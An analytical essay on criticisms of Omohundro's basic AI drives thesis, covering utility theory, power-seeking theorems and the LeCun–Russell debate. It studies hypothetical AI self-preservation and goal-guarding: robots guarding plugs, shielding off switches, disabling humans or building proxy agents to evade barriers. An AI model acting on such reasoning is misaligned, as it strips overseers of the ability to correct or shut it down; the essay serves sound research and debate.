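# Criticisms of Steve Omohundro's basic AI drives thesis

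## Omohundro's argument and its four premises

The basic AI drives thesis holds that almost any sufficiently capable AI system, even one with a goal as harmless as playing chess, will tend to improve itself, protect itself, guard its goal against change and acquire resources. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist and the founder of Self-Aware Systems, set out the thesis in a paper that he posted online in November 2007 and published in February 2008 in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that such a system may do a good deal of harm unless its designers take care to prevent it.

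A system seeks a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve something else, as a person might save money to buy a house. Omohundro claims that a few instrumental goals serve nearly every final goal, so someone who didn't know an AI's purpose could still predict part of its behavior. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this claim in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) into the instrumental convergence thesis, which covers intelligent agents of any kind across a wide range of final goals and situations.

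Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His claim is therefore conditional. A chess program that lets its operator switch it off does not refute the claim if somebody built in that compliance. A counterexample would be a capable, goal-seeking system that lacked the tendency even though nobody had designed or trained it out.

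Several people who broadly accept the reasoning dislike the word "drive". Bostrom points out that nobody says the typical person has a "drive" to fill out a tax return, although filing one serves many ends, and he worries that the term suggests an inner pull that willpower might resist. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, went further in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), arguing that Omohundro's "drives" are actions, not drives or goals. In his view, an agent of this kind has only the preferences its designers gave it, and will spy or lie only where doing so serves those preferences.

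### The chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his ten-minute talk at the Memphis conference in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) builds his case around a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to achieve a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. The goal can be anything. It also doesn't matter whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because in his view the same pressures act on all of them.

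A capable system can change its own software and hardware, and these changes matter more than ordinary moves because their effects last. A better search algorithm helps a game-playing robot in every later game, and an edit that garbles its goal does damage for just as long. So the robot has reason to improve itself carefully, studying its own workings and clarifying its goal before it alters anything. The programmers may have left the goal implicit in an algorithm, but later versions of the robot will make their own edits, and the robot needs to state its present goal explicitly if those edits are to serve it.

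Omohundro takes the form of that statement from economics. Suppose the programmers want the robot to play checkers as well. It now has to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function does the weighing: it is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Since the robot cannot be sure what will follow from its actions, it needs probabilities too. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, each weighted by its probability:

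EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An expected-utility maximizer picks the action for which this sum is highest. If utility is the number of games won, a tournament with ten certain wins scores 10 and one with an even chance of thirty wins or none scores 15, so the robot enters the second.

Omohundro argues that a self-improving system will come to act according to a utility function because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever being better off by their own standards. A second party could also charge them a fee for each leg of the trip. A series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent but ruinous together, is called a money pump. Omohundro relies on the expected utility theorem from economics to claim that any agent whose behavior fits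 no utility function can be exploited this way.

Markets and natural selection put pressure only on flaws that competitors already exploit. A machine that can inspect its own design could look for every flaw that anyone might one day exploit and fix it in advance. At its limit, this process produces the rational agent of economics textbooks. But Omohundro says the system will make these repairs only if they don't require too many resources, so real machines could keep many of their flaws.

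The drives then follow quickly. The robot judges any proposed change to its utility function by the function it has now. If someone tries to make it care about checkers, it will resist because it foresees playing fewer games of chess. Whether it also has reason to keep its measure of success accurate depends on how its designers wrote the goal. A robot built to maximize the number in its internal win counter can increase the counter and stop playing. This failure is known as wireheading, after the rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centers and refused food. Omohundro thinks a robot whose goal refers to actual games in the world would avoid this failure.

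A robot needs no separate instinct to protect itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 games next year if it stays on, but there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will unplug it before it starts. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 900. Guarding the plug takes up time worth five games and cuts the risk to one in a hundred, which raises the expected utility to 0.99 × 995, or about 985. The robot therefore guards the plug, even though nobody gave survival any value. It would stop if guarding meant giving up more than about 90 games, so the strength of the drive depends on how many games the robot must give up to resist.

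The last drive is to acquire resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Having more of them helps with almost any goal, and a system that values only chess has no built-in concern for whoever holds them now. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot that breaks into computers for processing power and robs banks to pay for chess tutors. If it believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it forms the subgoal of permanently stopping the roboticist, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

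The list of drives varies slightly between versions, in ways that matter little. The earlier paper "The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence" (2007) lists efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. The 2013 version drops creativity, adds self-improvement, and treats protecting the utility function as part of self-protection.

In the talk, Omohundro also considers how designers might keep such systems from improving themselves, and he calls the effort hopeless. If designers put operating-system barriers between the robot and its own code, he argues, the robot will treat them as one more problem to solve if changing its code would serve its goal. If designers instead give it a kind of revulsion at altering itself, it might build a proxy agent to run the improved computations, or add an interpreted layer on top of its basic program and make the changes there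 without altering its source code.

### The four premises

Omohundro does not number his steps, but the argument needs four premises:

1. A capable system chooses actions in the world to reach a goal.
2. Self-improvement pushes such a system toward maximizing expected utility.
3. For almost any goal, survival, an unchanged goal and more resources help.
4. Designers will not reliably counteract the result.

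Premise 1 is close to being Omohundro's definition of intelligence, so the remaining dispute is whether the systems people build fit that definition. Premise 2 is a prediction about where self-modification leads. Premise 3 gives reasons for a system to act, but a system may not act on a reason if it fails to notice it or has a stronger reason not to. Omohundro still writes of "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", which commits him to the strong reading of the thesis, that a generic AI very likely would develop the drives, rather than the weaker reading that it could.

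Omohundro argues least for premise 4. The examples in the talk make a fair case that a barrier is a poor safeguard against a system with strong reasons to get around it. They do not show that designers cannot give a system goals that leave it no such reasons, and Omohundro does not believe that either. He ends the talk by urging designers to build in human values. In 2013 he recommended cooperative goals together with laws and enforcement like those that keep most human sociopaths from causing harm. In 2016 he wrote that he had seen no evidence that aligning an AI's goals with human values is extremely hard, though simple proposals tend to bring the same behavior back in a more complicated form. He therefore treats premise 4 as a prediction about what happens when designers are careless or settle for simple fixes. A critic who expects designers to avoid both mistakes can accept everything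 else he says and still reject the alarming conclusion.

### The exceptions he grants

Omohundro himself describes three situations in which a system would not preserve its utility function. All three arise because the function is stored in physical memory and is therefore part of the world the system acts on.

One case is a utility function that refers to itself. Omohundro's example is a system whose utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function has the value zero. Such a system does best by overwriting the function. He regards this case as obscure and probably not something anyone would want to design. Another case is a utility function that takes up a significant amount of memory. The system may gain by deleting the parts that cover situations it never expects to meet, though he thinks this is unlikely too.

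The remaining case, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, involves other agents. A system in a conflict might add a term to its utility function that values retaliation against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating leaves the system worse off, and then reveal the new function to its rival. The threat is credible because the system would carry it out, so it deters the rival.

Omohundro dismisses all of these as odd cases. That seems too quick for the last one, which requires only that several capable agents deal with each other and can inspect each other's goals. Bostrom lists a friendlier version in which an agent adopts keeping its promises as a final goal, and lets others verify this, so that they will trade with it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) extend the idea to bargaining, threats and blackmail, and suggest that AIs in highly competitive surroundings might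 converge on nearly the same utility function, the one best suited to influencing other agents. Omohundro added cases of duress in 2013. An AI that has become very poor might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might prefer a partial rewrite of its goals to destruction.

If such cases turn out to be common, they weaken only one item in premise 3, the unchanged goal. The other two items largely hold, because a system that rewrites its goal to deter attackers is still protecting itself and its resources.

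Omohundro recognizes one more class of exceptions, which he calls "perverse" goals, such as a system's goal of turning itself off. The usual reasoning fails for these goals, but he considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

### The one-sentence version

Omohundro shortened the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). He argues that if a robot's goal is to play chess well, and "being turned off means that you play no chess", then the robot should try to stay on. He gives similar sentences for getting resources, resisting a change of goal, making copies and improving one's algorithms. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understands the logic and explains it to friends. The same reasoning underlies the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example, described in Scientific American, of a robot that disables its off switch in order to fetch coffee.

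This version of the argument no longer uses utility functions or the theorem about exploitation. It relies on premises 1 and 3 but not premise 2, so showing that capable systems need not become expected-utility maximizers does not weaken it.

The shorter argument also establishes less than the 2008 argument, which offered an economic explanation of why a partly consistent system would come to act on its instrumental reasons thoroughly and all the time. The 2016 sentence covers only what a chess player *should* do, other things being equal. It leaves open whether a particular machine will draw the inference and how much else it would sacrifice to stay on. The condition about being turned off can also fail, because a robot that cared about good chess being played by any machine would lose little if its operators unplugged it to make room for a stronger player.

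Omohundro had expected audiences to accept his argument and start working on safe designs. Instead, he recalls, people stood up red in the face and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. Others said that he was anthropomorphizing, or that the argument "only applies to evolved systems", only to systems built on logic, or only to emotional ones. Some attributed the argument to an insufficiently "feminine" view of intelligence, and some replied that machine autonomy is a myth.

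Omohundro's general answer is that the drives apply to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. He grants that evolution makes the drive to reproduce especially easy to understand, but he denies that only evolved systems have such drives. This answer successfully defends the logic of his argument, since the chess sentence does not mention evolution. The charge of anthropomorphism also fails against that logic, because a machine can have a reason to stay switched on without fearing death. An objector can still question premise 1 by asking whether anything other than evolution would produce a machine that pursues goals in the required sense.

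If even bacteria have the drives, then the drives alone do not make a system dangerous. The danger in the chess robot example must come from how capable the robot is and how little it values besides chess.

Mark Waser, another early participant in the artificial general intelligence conferences, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the usefulness of instrumental goals. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence*, Waser (2008) restates his view that ethical behavior is an attractor for goal-driven intelligent systems, meaning that they tend to move toward it. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, he reasons that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals.

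## Do theorems about rational agents support the drives?

Omohundro's second premise, that self-improvement pushes a capable system toward maximizing expected utility, rests on the threat of money pumps. The simplest case is his example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose the agent will pay $1 to move to a city it likes better. From Memphis it pays to reach Chicago, then New York, then Memphis again. It has spent $3 to return to where it started, and it will pay to go around again. If it dropped any one of the three preferences, it could rank the cities from best to worst, and it would stop paying once it reached the top one.

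### What the expected utility theorem assumes

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the expected utility theorem in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four assumptions:

- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
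- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X (with Z otherwise) to the same chance of Y (with Z otherwise).
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

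An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The theorem is not about losing money, so Omohundro's use of it needs a further argument showing that an agent that violates any one of the four conditions exposes itself to a sure loss. The three-cities example shows this only for circular preferences.

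### Would a real system make the repairs?

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) accept the link between irrationality and exploitation but ask whether it would lead a real system to change. They distinguish a weak reading of Omohundro's thesis, that an AI could develop the drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. They consider the weak reading nearly certain. Each step a chess machine takes toward the drives makes it better at chess, so each is consistent with its original programming. The strong reading depends on assumptions for which they find no real evidence in Omohundro's paper.

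Armstrong and colleagues offer humans as a counterexample. If an AI could have any motivation that a person can have, people should show the drives too. Yet few people resemble expected-utility maximizers. Financial traders may come closest, but only at work. Many people reject high-powered careers, and some avoid sharpening their minds, like the Puritan minister John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan. Omohundro had cited the $8 billion human self-improvement industry as evidence for his thesis. Armstrong and colleagues reply that people who don't want to improve themselves must then count as evidence against it.

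Omohundro has a partial reply. People cannot read and rewrite their own brains, and his argument is about machines that can. This difference may explain why humans have not become perfectly rational, but not why so many show no wish to.

Even a machine with access to its own code might not fix its flaws. Omohundro concedes that calculating the expected utility of every possible action takes more computation than any real system has, so the machine could get only part of the benefit of fixing them. A system that is exploitable in theory may also lose little in practice. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they rarely fall for the same blatant trick repeatedly. A maximizer would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, but a system that is not yet a maximizer has no reason to see them that way. Groups of agents might even choose to remain somewhat irrational to stay cohesive.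 The pressure to reform is greatest in a competitive environment, where somebody is likely to find the weakness and exploit it.

Another objection is that Omohundro's drive to preserve goals can conflict with the drive to become rational. A maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes. A system that understands itself poorly, and whose goals are scattered through its code, may reasonably doubt that it can write them all down. If it turned itself into a maximizer, it could permanently lose some of those goals, and further self-improvement would make the loss worse. Such a system would protect its goals by refusing to become the kind of agent that premise 2 describes.

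Armstrong and colleagues did not dismiss Omohundro on these grounds. They compare his agent to the supply and demand curves of economics. Such a model can be useful even where it is wrong, because a designer can ask how a particular system would depart from it. They also observe that critics had proposed many easy ways to dispose of the danger, and that defenders of the thesis had found a flaw in each.

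### Any behavior maximizes something

The same analysis includes a remark that any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function, possibly a very obscure one. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, turned this into an objection to the whole line of reasoning. Take any agent and write down what it does after every possible history *h* of the world. Then define a utility function that rewards it for doing exactly that:

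U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent does in fact take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent maximizes this function perfectly, whatever it does. One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. It counts as an expected-utility maximizer, and nobody can exploit it, but it acquires no resources and doesn't protect itself. (A robot built to maximize its lifetime number of twitches would have a reason to protect itself, because breaking down would reduce the total.) So we can't predict anything about an agent's behavior just from knowing that it is coherent, meaning that a single utility function can describe its preferences.

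The trick works because the utility function scores whole histories, not just the final state of the world. Paying $3 to return to Memphis is a loss if the traveler's utility depends only on the city it ends up in, but may be a fair price if it values the trip. The theorem does not determine whether the agent cares about the trip or only the destination.

This objection is weaker against Omohundro than against people who hoped to derive dangerous goals from mathematics alone. As Shah points out, Omohundro argues from goals to utility maximization, so premise 1 already excludes the twitching robot. Shah also expects that a system maximizing an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, because only a fairly simple function can be written out.

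In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is still a pressure to consistently do whatever makes favored outcomes more likely. This pressure is easy to picture in a system that already cares about outcomes, however messily, because it has a reason to drop habits that get in the way. Training can add to the pressure if developers score a system on what it achieves, since they then mark down strategies that go in circles. They are unlikely to end up with a robot that values circling for its own sake.

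These are good reasons to expect goal-directed machines, and Shah does not deny that people may build them. But the reasons are facts about developers and training methods, and establishing them requires empirical evidence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts Shah's logical point that coherence is consistent with any behavior.

### Preferences with gaps

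Shah granted that an agent must look like an expected-utility maximizer or be open to exploitation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley disagrees in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He finds that none of the theorems AI safety writers usually cite proves the claim, which he traces to Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI, where Omohundro tried to derive the expected utility theorem from an absence of vulnerabilities. Thornley argues that Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so mistook a ban on circular preferences for a requirement to rank all options.

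Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences are incomplete.

A gap seems to expose the agent to a money pump. Suppose the agent prefers the egg (A) to the same egg minus a dollar (A-minus), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. It can take A now, or give A up and choose between B and A-minus. It may give up A because it doesn't prefer A to B, and then pick A-minus because it doesn't prefer B to A-minus. It has then lost a dollar for nothing, although it knew in advance what every choice would be.

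Thornley proposes that the agent refuse any option worse than one it earlier turned down. An agent that has turned down A then refuses A-minus and takes B. It gives up nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred A-minus to B. He shows that an agent following this policy avoids every money pump of this kind without ever acting against a preference, provided that it has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming and can reason backward from the last one.

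Yet no utility function describes this agent, because it would have to give B the same number as both A and A-minus, and give A a higher number than A-minus.

The policy does not protect the traveler, whose strict preferences form a circle. But an agent can avoid such a circle and still fall far short of the theorem's four conditions. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four in 2022, but his arguments for three of them assume the fourth, completeness, and no longer apply if completeness is rejected.

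One reader commented that the post was wrong and asked for a more compelling case against completeness. *Why Not Subagents?* considers a more substantial reply, which treats an agent with incomplete preferences as a group of smaller agents that can make contracts with each other. For example, suppose a committee has two members, each with a veto. Tomorrow they will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One offer gives the first member 3 units of utility and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. If both members use their vetoes, they get nothing. If they agree today to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain 1. Once they sign that contract, the committee behaves as though it were maximizing the sum of its members' utilities.

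Thornley's policy protects the committee from sure losses but doesn't secure this gain, so a system that can renegotiate with itself may well close the gaps in its preferences over time. But the reply only works if the system has internal parts that can make and keep bargains, and a system with incomplete preferences may not have them. The reply gives premise 2 a plausible mechanism, which is less than Omohundro hoped to get from the theorem.

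### Formal models of resource seeking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to formalize part of premise 3, the claim that more resources help with almost any goal. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent chooses a strategy that maximizes the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state.

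Suppose people live in a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. If the agent can extract resources there and eventually recover whatever it uses to do so, as with solar panels that generate the energy it took to build them, and if those resources let it do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy involves extracting them. The agent still extracts them if it cares only a little about the region. Let *u* be the best total the agent can reach elsewhere without the extra resources, *v* the total it can reach with them, and *c* the most that the state of the human region can matter to it. The agent takes the resources whenever *v* > *u* + *c*. For example, it takes them if *u* is 100, *v* is 130 and *c* is 20.

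Their toy example is a universe made of bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by permanently ruining a bit, which they call burning it, and uses a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region of ten bits, and there are at least ten 0s elsewhere, it burns at least nine of the ten. If it does care about the region, it burns or sets to 1 at least nine of them. Either way, it ignores what the inhabitants might have wanted. The model also counts against Waser's claim that cooperation is itself a convergent goal, because the agent trades with people only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking.

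The conclusion depends heavily on the setup, in which extra resources never hurt the agent, and the agent knows how its universe works and always finds the best strategy. The agent also stands outside that universe, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge makes self-preservation awkward to model. Their theorems therefore support the drive to acquire resources but add little to the case for drives to survive or to keep the same goal. They also concede that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

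Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such results fall well short of predicting a catastrophe. An agent might not pursue a resource that would help it reach one goal, because it has other goals too. Money would help Thorstad in many ways, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Agents that do pursue power may not want it badly enough to disempower humanity permanently. In the universe of bits, the agent drains the human region to benefit other regions only if somebody has given the human region a low weight. If designers gave it a high weight, the agent would move resources into it. Designers could also have the agent multiply the utility of each act by the probability that people would judge the act not to be catastrophic.

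Benson-Tilsen and Soares would answer that a high weight is not enough, because an agent that cares about a region rearranges it to suit its own utility function, and human preferences are too complicated for that function to match them by luck. Thorstad replies that this claim goes beyond anything they prove. He is right, and the theorems cannot settle the matter because the utility function is one of their inputs. His objection is less serious for Omohundro, who claimed only that the drives appear unless somebody counteracts them, and choosing a safer utility function is one way to do that.

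*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), examines what an optimal agent does under most ways of assigning rewards, without assuming that resources are useful. It uses Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of a task made of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of what follows each action. In a simplified case, an agent can shut down for good or enter a room with two states, either of which it can stay in forever. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two room states in six different orders. An agent that cares about the long run heads for the 3, which is in the room in four of the six orders, so by this count most reward functions favor staying on.

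Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. Someone could object that a sophisticated agent would see the ten states as much alike and value them similarly, but this objection abandons the method of counting states, which the argument about shutdown relied on. If we accept the result instead, giving agents a Dreamland would be an easy way to keep them harmless.

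Thorstad also doubts that counting reward functions reveals much about machines whose designers choose the rewards. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggested in 2022 that different reward settings would instill different internal goals in an advanced system, and that most of those goals would favor seeking power. They offered this as speculation, and it would need evidence from trained systems.

J. Dmitri Gallow's "Instrumental Divergence" also assumes little about what an agent wants. As Thorstad reports the results, Gallow finds only a few general tendencies: agents favor keeping their options open, preserving their current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. The list does not include acquiring resources, and the omission counts against a central part of premise 3. But it does include preserving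 current goals, the drive that looked most vulnerable when agents could bargain by rewriting their goals. Agents might also acquire resources as a means of keeping their options open. Turner and colleagues conjecture something similar but do not prove it.

The dispute continued in October 2026, when Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, quoted Gallow's remark that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair". Arepo, who claims no expertise in the field, argues that people have used the term "instrumental convergence" so loosely that the thesis may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world. This complaint has some force against the general thesis but less against Omohundro's chess robot example, because he made specific predictions about it.

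### Which objections reach the 2016 version

Omohundro's one-sentence argument of 2016 does not depend on these theorems. A chess robot cannot play chess when it is off, even if it has circular preferences about cities or a gap in its preferences between eggs and albums. Shah's twitching robot has no goal of the required kind, so it bears on premise 1 and not on the inference. Gallow asks what follows when an agent's goals could be almost anything, whereas the chess robot's goal is known.

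Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue applies to the 2016 version, because a robot that also cared about its operators' wishes might have a stronger reason to let them switch it off. Armstrong and colleagues' doubts about the strong reading apply for the same reason.

Thornley's gaps could also matter if designers put them in the right place. For example, a robot might prefer winning to losing in any game it plays but have no preference between continuing to play and being switched off. It would still try to win, but the 2016 sentence would not imply that it has a reason to resist being switched off.

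## LeCun, Russell and Pinker on whether machines would want to survive

Russell's coffee robot, an example closely related to Omohundro's one-sentence argument, became the subject of a public quarrel in September 2019. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link on Facebook to *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance.

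A commenter named Elliot Olds replied that the people most worried about AI do not rely on any such drive. They think an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown because it could not make money afterwards. Olds had never seen LeCun address this point. Stuart Russell also joined the discussion, as did Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, who pressed LeCun for an answer and tried to summarize the dispute. Zador, Francesca Rossi and Richard Mallah commented too. A reader later posted the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

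### Does the wish to survive come from evolution?

In their Scientific American article, Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence only supplies the means to a goal and "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do." People tend to associate intelligence with dominance because, among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain dominance, which helped them reproduce. The article cites other clever animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection.

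The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had already made much the same case in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He wrote, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," and accused AI pessimists of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), he added that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos of the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners.

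These comparisons show that intelligence can exist without a taste for dominance. They are much weaker evidence about survival, since elephants and orangutans of both sexes try to stay alive. Alex Turner, lead author on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, later pointed out that the argument also has a logical gap, because the fact that evolution produces a survival instinct doesn't mean that nothing else can. Omohundro had answered the evolutionary objection years earlier by denying that only evolved systems have the drives.

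The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a better version of the objection in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress. Boudry writes that no chess engine resists a reboot when it is about to deliver mate, even though it can't checkmate anyone while unplugged. He thinks evolved creatures have goals that persist from one situation to the next, whereas a chess engine's "goal" covers a single game or even a single move.

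Boudry is right about chess engines, but they can choose only legal moves and have no representation of the plug. They therefore don't meet Omohundro's first premise, that the system chooses actions in the world to reach a goal. Boudry's point about persistent goals matters more, because designers might be able to keep a machine's goals narrow even after they let it act freely in a house or on a computer network.

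Pinker disputed the coffee argument in a podcast conversation with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020). He called it a fallacy to conclude that an intelligent system must maximize its own survival "at all costs". He pointed out that his iPhone doesn't stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings because evolution programmed it to protect the colony rather than itself.

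The iPhone also fails the first premise. The bee does pursue something like a goal without protecting itself "at all costs", but Omohundro's chess robot wouldn't protect itself at all costs either. Russell had invited that reading, though, when he told Vanity Fair that a robot would kill anyone who threatened it on its way to get coffee, "because any risk to the coffee has to be countered". Whether that is true depends on what the robot would have to give up to counter the risk.

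### The coffee robot in numbers

In 2019, Russell replied to LeCun with a Markov decision process simple enough to check by hand. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy is to press the button and then fetch the coffee, even though nobody has given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

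Russell gave no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching the coffee, and the chance that the human shuts it down first is 0.05. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.95. If it disables the human first, it is certain to get the coffee, and its reward is 1 minus any penalty for disabling the human. Disabling the human is therefore the better choice if the penalty is less than 0.05. In Russell's version, pressing the button that disables the human carries no penalty, so any chance of a shutdown is enough to make the robot press it.

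LeCun answered that "simple terms in the objective" would prevent such behavior. In this example he is correct. A penalty of more than 0.05 for disabling a human removes the motive, however cheap the button is. But suppose that the robot can also put a shield around its off switch, and that the designers did not think to penalize that:

| What the robot does | Expected reward with no penalty | Expected reward with a penalty of 0.10 for disabling the human |
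|---|---|---|
| Leaves the human and the switch alone | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Disables the human, at a cost of 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Shields the switch, at a cost of 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The robot disables the human if there is no penalty. Adding the penalty leads the robot to shield the switch instead, so the human is unharmed but can no longer turn the robot off.

Zador argued that a robot powerful enough to wipe out humanity would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as "an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch". He meant this as reassurance. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes researchers are trying to avoid.

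The designers could penalize shielding as well, but then the robot might take a route through rooms where the human can't reach it. A more promising approach is to penalize resistance in general. Boudry suggests the rule "Never resist shutdown or reprogramming", and the robot's reward falls to zero if it breaks the rule. This works well before the robot sets out, because resistance is worth 0 and cooperation is worth 0.95.

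The rule is weaker once a shutdown is certain. The robot then gets no reward whether it cooperates or is caught resisting, so even a slight chance of resisting undetected gives it a reason to resist. A penalty that takes the reward below zero could fix this. The designers would still need the robot to classify its own actions correctly, including ones they never imagined, and it would have a reason to exploit any mistake.

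LeCun is right that a penalty can cancel the motive, but Russell is also right that penalizing one action leaves others open. We can't tell from the MDP how often designers will overlook an action that needs a penalty.

### Would anyone leave out the brakes?

LeCun denied misunderstanding the coffee argument. He thought it would matter only in a fantasy world whose engineers were brilliant enough to build superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them objectives without safeguards. He wrote that the argument was a bit like warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when nobody would have a reason to leave out the brakes.

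Pinker had made the same complaint in Popular Science, where he called the usual disaster scenarios "self-refuting". In his view, they require designers who can build an all-powerful AI but give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to rewire human brains but wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker argued that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install.

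The part about the AI is hard to reconcile with Pinker's own view of motives. If goals are separate from intelligence, a brilliant machine can understand what its designers meant and still pursue the goal they gave it. In the 2020 conversation, Russell accused Pinker of using "intelligent" to mean behaving as we would wish.

The part about the designers is harder to dismiss, and Russell took his best example from LeCun's own company. To show that people can correct objectives when problems surface, LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clickthroughs several years earlier and dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell asked why Facebook had needed to change them. The platform was not very smart, he wrote, but constant contact with a vast number of users made it very powerful, and the company had still given it the wrong objective.

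LeCun found the story unremarkable. Societies adjust laws and incentives all the time when they see bad effects, and he expected machines to be easier to correct than people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. He thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and should do so whenever bad effects emerge. He thought they might also agree on the need for an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through interaction, much as parents teach children.

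Facebook's change of course supports both men, because competent people deployed a bad objective at enormous scale and then replaced it. But the platform could not anticipate or interfere with the replacement. A system of the kind Omohundro describes could do both, and it would judge the new objective by the old one. For the coffee robot, an update that told it to stop fetching coffee would be as bad as a shutdown. The robot therefore has a reason to resist LeCun's updates as well as being switched off, unless its designers have already dealt with that reason.

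Russell's other example was the fossil fuel industry. LeCun had claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied that nobody designed corporations to endanger the climate, yet oil companies foresaw global warming decades ago and campaigned successfully against action on it. In this example, companies with a bad objective did resist attempts at correction. Pinker suggested a simpler explanation in 2020, that people like energy and fossil fuels are the most convenient source. Corporations are also made up of people, so their behavior cannot establish that a machine without an evolutionary history would act the same way.

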